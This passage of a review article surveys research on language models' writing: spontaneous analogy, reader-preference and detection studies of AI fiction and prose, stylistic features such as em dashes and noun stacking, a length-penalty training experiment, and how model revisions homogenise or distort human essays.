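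The other test used parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded". A probe of a small Llama model scored 0.93, while the model scored only 0.18 when prompted. But parallel phrases are usually close together, and a program given only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The models had to rank candidates listed in random order, which removed most of that clue. The gap between the probe and the model may therefore have more to do with the phrases' positions than with any knowledge of rhetoric that the model fails to express.

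### Finding an analogy unprompted

In these tests, the researchers supply the material to compare, but a writer who wants to explain electric current has to come up with the comparison to water. Hofstadter is especially interested in moments when an analogy comes to mind unasked. Once, while trying to rearrange the letters of an acquaintance's surname into a word, he hoped for a clever solution that began with a silent "k". As that hope faded, he remembered standing at the end of a pier in Denmark about fifteen years earlier, hoping that a friend would spot him. The two scenes had almost nothing in common except a romantic idea that was unlikely to work.

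In experiments, people mostly recall cases that resemble the new one on the surface, even when a less similar case would be more useful. Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander objected that storing and retrieving stories in a laboratory is unnatural. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a later study that avoided this problem by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They were asked to find a persuasive analogy for a new situation. When the situation looked like a scene from the film, 70% of them used the film, but only 30% did when it had the same structure and looked different. Experts do better within their own field.

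The closest evidence about models is a small test in Webb and colleagues' 2022 paper. In the test problem, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution only after reading a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. But when two irrelevant stories accompanied the one about the general, GPT-3 missed the solution until the researchers told it to consider the stories. People show the same pattern.

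GPT-3's failure to use a story in its prompt supports the critics, but this was an informal test of a 2022 model. Webb and colleagues also point out that GPT-3 has no memory of past episodes to search for analogies, which matters if the best analogies come from private experience. In a letter that Gary Marcus reprinted in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter calls models' writing about consciousness glib and contrasts it with having experiences in the physical world. But readers have never stood on Hofstadter's pier, and most analogies in print draw on things readers already know. Hofstadter himself lists proverbs, books and films among the things that new situations call to mind, and models have read about all of these.

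Gentner regards most metaphors as analogies, so research on metaphor provides some newer evidence. People gave higher ratings to metaphors that writers had produced with a model's ideas, so models can suggest apt comparisons on request, even if they compare time to a river too often. The film study would be a good next test for current models, because they can also describe the plots of popular films and 30% is a modest score to beat.

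## Extended prose compared with human writing

The writer of a story or an essay has to choose apt words, control the imagery and keep a suitable tone for hundreds of words or more. Some researchers compare models with people at this task by asking readers which text they prefer, or which one they think a person wrote. Others count features such as pronouns, stacked nouns and rare word pairs. The results can conflict, because readers may prefer a text that a detection program easily identifies as a model's.

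### Imitating established authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The models and writers followed detailed prompts about what to include in each passage. They wrote up to 450 words per passage in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

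Readers compared a human passage with a model's, without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style and the better written one. The 28 writers were the expert readers and never judged their own work, and another 516 college-educated people took part online. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

At first, the models had only instructions and some examples of the author's writing. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. The table gives the odds ratios and the estimated share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won. An odds ratio above 1 favours the model.

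| Readers | Judged on | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning | Won by the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds that readers pick the model's passage by the odds that they pick the human one. If the model wins with probability p, the ratio is the square of p/(1 − p), so a model that wins 74% of the time gets a ratio of about 8. A ratio of 0.13 means that experts judging quality chose the prompted models' passages about 27% of the time and the human ones about 73%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper that also used 131 lay judges, reports that experts preferred the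 human text 82.7% of the time. The exact size of the experts' preference is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly large.

Lay judges and experts seem to have looked for different things. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the judges' reasons, they found that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Lay judges hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement score for quality with the prompted models was 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Their average preference for AI text therefore combines very different tastes.

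Fine-tuning removed much of what the experts had disliked. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it never flagged a human passage. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less likely the experts were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. The amount of text an author had published made little difference to the result.

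The fine-tuned model still wrote one token at a time, so autoregressive generation can't explain why the experts rejected the prompted passages. The assistant's usual style is a better explanation. This is strong evidence that such a system can write literary prose, at least over a page or so.

However, imitating a voice is easier than developing one. Han Kang had already invented the style that the model learned from her books. Training on an author's complete works also gave the model an advantage in style, while the human writers had to work in someone else's voice and may write better in their own. The prompts specified the content, so the contest didn't test whether a model can find something worth writing about.

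The passages were also too short to need much of a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept them short partly because models at the time couldn't balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, though the researchers expected that to change. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model's quality is the least certain figure in the table, with a 95% confidence interval that corresponds to winning 52% to 63% of comparisons.

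### Stories that absorb readers

*Bot or not*, a study by researchers at Villanova University, compared complete short stories written by people and by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, each participant read one story by a person or by ChatGPT. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing. They also gave higher ratings when they believed, correctly or not, that a person had written the story. The highest ratings went to AI stories that readers thought a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

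The study led to headlines such as Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the published experiment had 1,682 readers but only three stories by people and three by ChatGPT, which is weak evidence for such a general claim. Having many readers makes the ratings of those six stories more precise, but it can't show how ChatGPT's stories compare with human stories in general. With only three human stories, one dull one could lower the human average considerably.

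Other studies found the opposite. For *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues asked ChatGPT and 100 students to write stories from similar prompts. The model's stories had fewer personal pronouns and expressed more positive emotion. In a second experiment, 380 readers were less absorbed by them than by the students' stories. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. The choice of stories and improvements in the models may both explain some of the difference in findings.

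Enjoying a story in an experiment is also different from choosing to buy it. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less well than human-written ones. Sales also depend on covers, marketing and an author's existing readers, so they are weak evidence about the writing. But they are a reason not to assume that a preference in a short test carries over to whole books.

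Readers' preferences are the most direct evidence that a text works for them, which is part of full fluency, but they don't show which abilities made it work. Readers can prefer a clear, well-organised story with no fresh expressions, especially if they care most about whether it is easy to follow.

### Telling model text from human text

The judge in a conversational Turing test can ask questions, change the subject and return to something said earlier. Even Carchidi grants that models like GPT-4 can pass this test. Most of the recent studies of prose are less demanding, because participants read a finished text and judge who wrote it.

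In two further experiments in *Bot or not*, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story and guessed where each came from, but did no better than chance. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about AI did somewhat better, but those who knew a lot about fiction did not. Similarly, in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish human news articles from those by any of six models.

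People did better in *A moral Turing test* (2026), where they read justifications for moral and other choices. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%. A justification shows how its writer reasons, so it may give readers more clues than a news report in a standard format.

A program may detect differences between texts that readers can't tell apart, as Pangram did with the prompted literary passages. Readers may also look for the wrong signs. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) cites a study which found that the features separating AI text from human text don't necessarily predict which human texts readers accuse of being AI-written.

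A model that passes such a test avoids conspicuous mistakes but may not write well, since a good imitation of dull or clumsy human writing would also pass. Failing is equally hard to interpret, because readers may recognize a model's text by its unusual polish. The test is most informative when the human texts are excellent and the readers know what to look for. The contest on literary style, which used expert readers, met both conditions, and many of the 21 writers interviewed afterwards said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

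### Counting differences in style

Counting features of a text doesn't rely on readers' guesses, but it can't show whether a difference is a fault. Roongta and colleagues, at the startup Slashy, collected 19,928 texts by 18 models to measure "slop", the stiff and repetitive prose that many readers associate with AI. The models' tasks included declining a discount and writing a cover letter.

In all four kinds of writing, the typical model used words commonly seen as signs of AI writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", no more often than people did. All 18 models also had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every kind of writing, so the researchers dropped their plan to treat a narrow vocabulary as a sign of slop.

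The clearest difference was in punctuation. Models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the human average was never above 0.041. But the human texts were old emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, whose writers may not have bothered to type em dashes. These texts also weren't responses to the tasks the models were given. When website visitors picked the sloppier of two texts, their votes did not confirm the researchers' ranking of the models, but were too noisy to refute it. A model's prose can therefore be statistically unusual without readers thinking it worse.

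A difference from human writing matters more if it makes a text harder to understand. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, start from the common complaint that AI text has recently become harder to read. They cite Reinhart and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs write like humans?*, on the dense, noun-heavy style of language models, and add constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading.

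| Construction | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | "reader-patience budget" | The next word is hard to predict |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject doesn't fit the literal meaning |
| Stacked nouns | "class-time shutdown requirement" | The reader has to work out which noun modifies which |
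| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks the start of the clause |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader has to remember the subject until the verb |

Good writers use all of these, and none is an error. "The job you hate," for example, is ordinary English. Their effect on the prose depends on how often they occur together and whether an easier wording was available.

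Clark and colleagues studied 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small Llama and Olmo models at different stages of training. They collected 120 conversations on everyday topics, 45 coding sessions in which a model repaired software, and 980 essays. In the conversations and coding sessions, another model played the human user.

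All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often used inanimate subjects with verbs such as "eat" or "promise". In conversation, most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

The comparisons with human writing are less convincing than they seem. For rare word sequences and inanimate subjects, the only human texts compared were high-scoring essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Professional essayists might also use more unusual word pairs and figurative verbs than these pupils do. For conversation, the human text came from film and television subtitles, which contain many short lines.

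For a closer comparison, Clark and colleagues translated each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back into English, which usually preserves the meaning while changing the wording. If "it bites" comes back as "it causes a problem", an easier wording was available that the model didn't use. After translation, nearly all the larger models' texts had fewer rare word pairs, and most had fewer nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that".

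Translation programs tend to prefer common wording, so they would probably make unusual human prose plainer too. But texts by the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed much less, so the translation program can't be the whole explanation. Within the Olmo family, the effect was smallest in the base model, larger in the Instruct version, and largest in Think, which reasons before answering.

The differences were generally smaller in essays than in conversations and coding sessions. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may lead models to compress what they write. If so, a reader who judges a model by a single finished text may miss habits that would become obvious in a conversation.

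This study shows that models use constructions associated with difficulty, but it had no readers, so it did not measure how well anyone understood the texts. Models' use of these constructions can change between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

### Training for right answers instead of readers

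Clark and colleagues think the style results from a change in what developers reward. Human languages have to be reasonably easy to produce and understand, and sentences that regularly confuse listeners tend to fall out of use. A model trained to predict human text learns wording that people have shaped for one another. Later training on mathematics and code rewards a correct answer, whether or not anyone can follow the explanation. If that training also favors using fewer tokens, the model may learn to compress its language in ways that make it harder to read.

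To test part of this idea, they trained a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn a structured description of an event into an English sentence. The model could choose between a longer and a shorter wording, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". A program rewarded it for a correct sentence and subtracted a small penalty for each token. Both wordings counted as correct, so only the penalty favoured the shorter one.

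Some runs also had a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. In those runs, the ideal result follows the same formula as training on human preferences. If the shorter wording saves Δ tokens, each token costs λ and the KL penalty has strength β, training should multiply the ratio of short to long wordings by

e^(λΔ/β)

With the experiment's largest length penalty, 0.1 per token, and β = 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by e^2.5, or about 12. If two wordings started out equally likely and differed in length by one token, the shorter would end up with a 92% chance and the longer with 8%.

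The experiment agreed with the general prediction. With the KL penalty, the model's preference for shorter wordings grew gradually as the length penalty per token rose. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98% of the time. With neither penalty, runs settled anywhere from never choosing the shorter wording to always choosing it.

People choose between these wordings according to context. For example, they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which gives the listener some warning. A model that always leaves out "that" writes correct English but doesn't give the reader this warning.

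The preference also spread to constructions that weren't in the training, such as "sure the door was locked" instead of "sure that the door was locked". It spread much less to unrelated patterns. The researchers tested four of these, and only one changed. "The old house's roof" replaced "the roof of the old house", but only when there was no KL penalty.

The experiment shows that a penalty on length can change grammar without anyone asking for dense prose. The researchers couldn't observe how companies trained the leading assistants, so they couldn't establish whether this happened to them. The experiment also concerned pairs like these, whereas many complaints about assistants concern odd verbs and strings of nouns. The pattern in the Olmo models is consistent with the hypothesis, but the Think and Instruct versions learned from different examples as well as different rewards.

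If the hypothesis is right, base models should write more clearly than models with further training, contrary to the criticism that models write badly because they learn to predict rather than to communicate. In this study, the Olmo base model showed less of the difficult style than the versions with further training. A developer who wants to keep the base model's clearer wording through later training can also reward clarity.

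### When a model revises human writing

An editor has to improve a text without replacing what its author meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

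The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, most students' revisions were 0.2 to 0.3 away from their drafts. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku changed the least of the models, averaging 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions were above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed 31–56% of the pronouns and used 40–87% more adjectives. The students' revisions usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

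Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those relied on it heavily. The heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without access to produce an essay that took neither side. They also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about equally satisfied with them.

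The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, so the model may not have caused all of the extra neutrality. The experiment with the students' drafts doesn't have this problem, because every model revised the same essays.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied differences between writers by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. Rewriting usually made the texts more alike in complexity, reducing the variance by 21–50% where the change was statistically significant. The reduction was largest when Llama 3 rephrased the stories, but variance increased when it corrected the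 grammar of the abstracts.

The rewritten texts also revealed less about their writers. A program that predicted a writer's age group scored 0.35 on original texts and 0.26 on rewritten ones, compared with 0.24 for random guessing. Programs also more often classified the writers of rewritten texts as older, male and politically liberal.

Sourati and colleagues followed Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts, and found that the variance in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. The variance in abstracts was already falling, but then fell faster. Rises in detected AI text predicted later falls in variance for the stories and abstracts but not for the news. These findings support a link with AI use, but other changes over the same period could also have contributed.

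The two studies of revision seem to disagree about whether models preserve meaning. Sourati and colleagues report that models mostly did, since 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. But such scores depend heavily on topic and shared wording. Swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in one sentence would barely change an essay's score, although it could reverse the conclusion.

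Abdulhai and colleagues base their description of large shifts in meaning on similar vectors, which also pick up changes in style. Their examples of reversed or missing claims are better evidence, but they don't show how often such changes happen. The models and instructions also differed. It seems that a model asked to polish a text usually keeps its subject and general content but doesn't reliably keep its position.

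How people use a model also matters. In the experiment on money and happiness, 28 of the people with access used the model only for information or advice, wrote most of the text themselves, or didn't use it at all. Their essays were about as varied as those of people without access, and they were just as likely to feel that the writing was their own.
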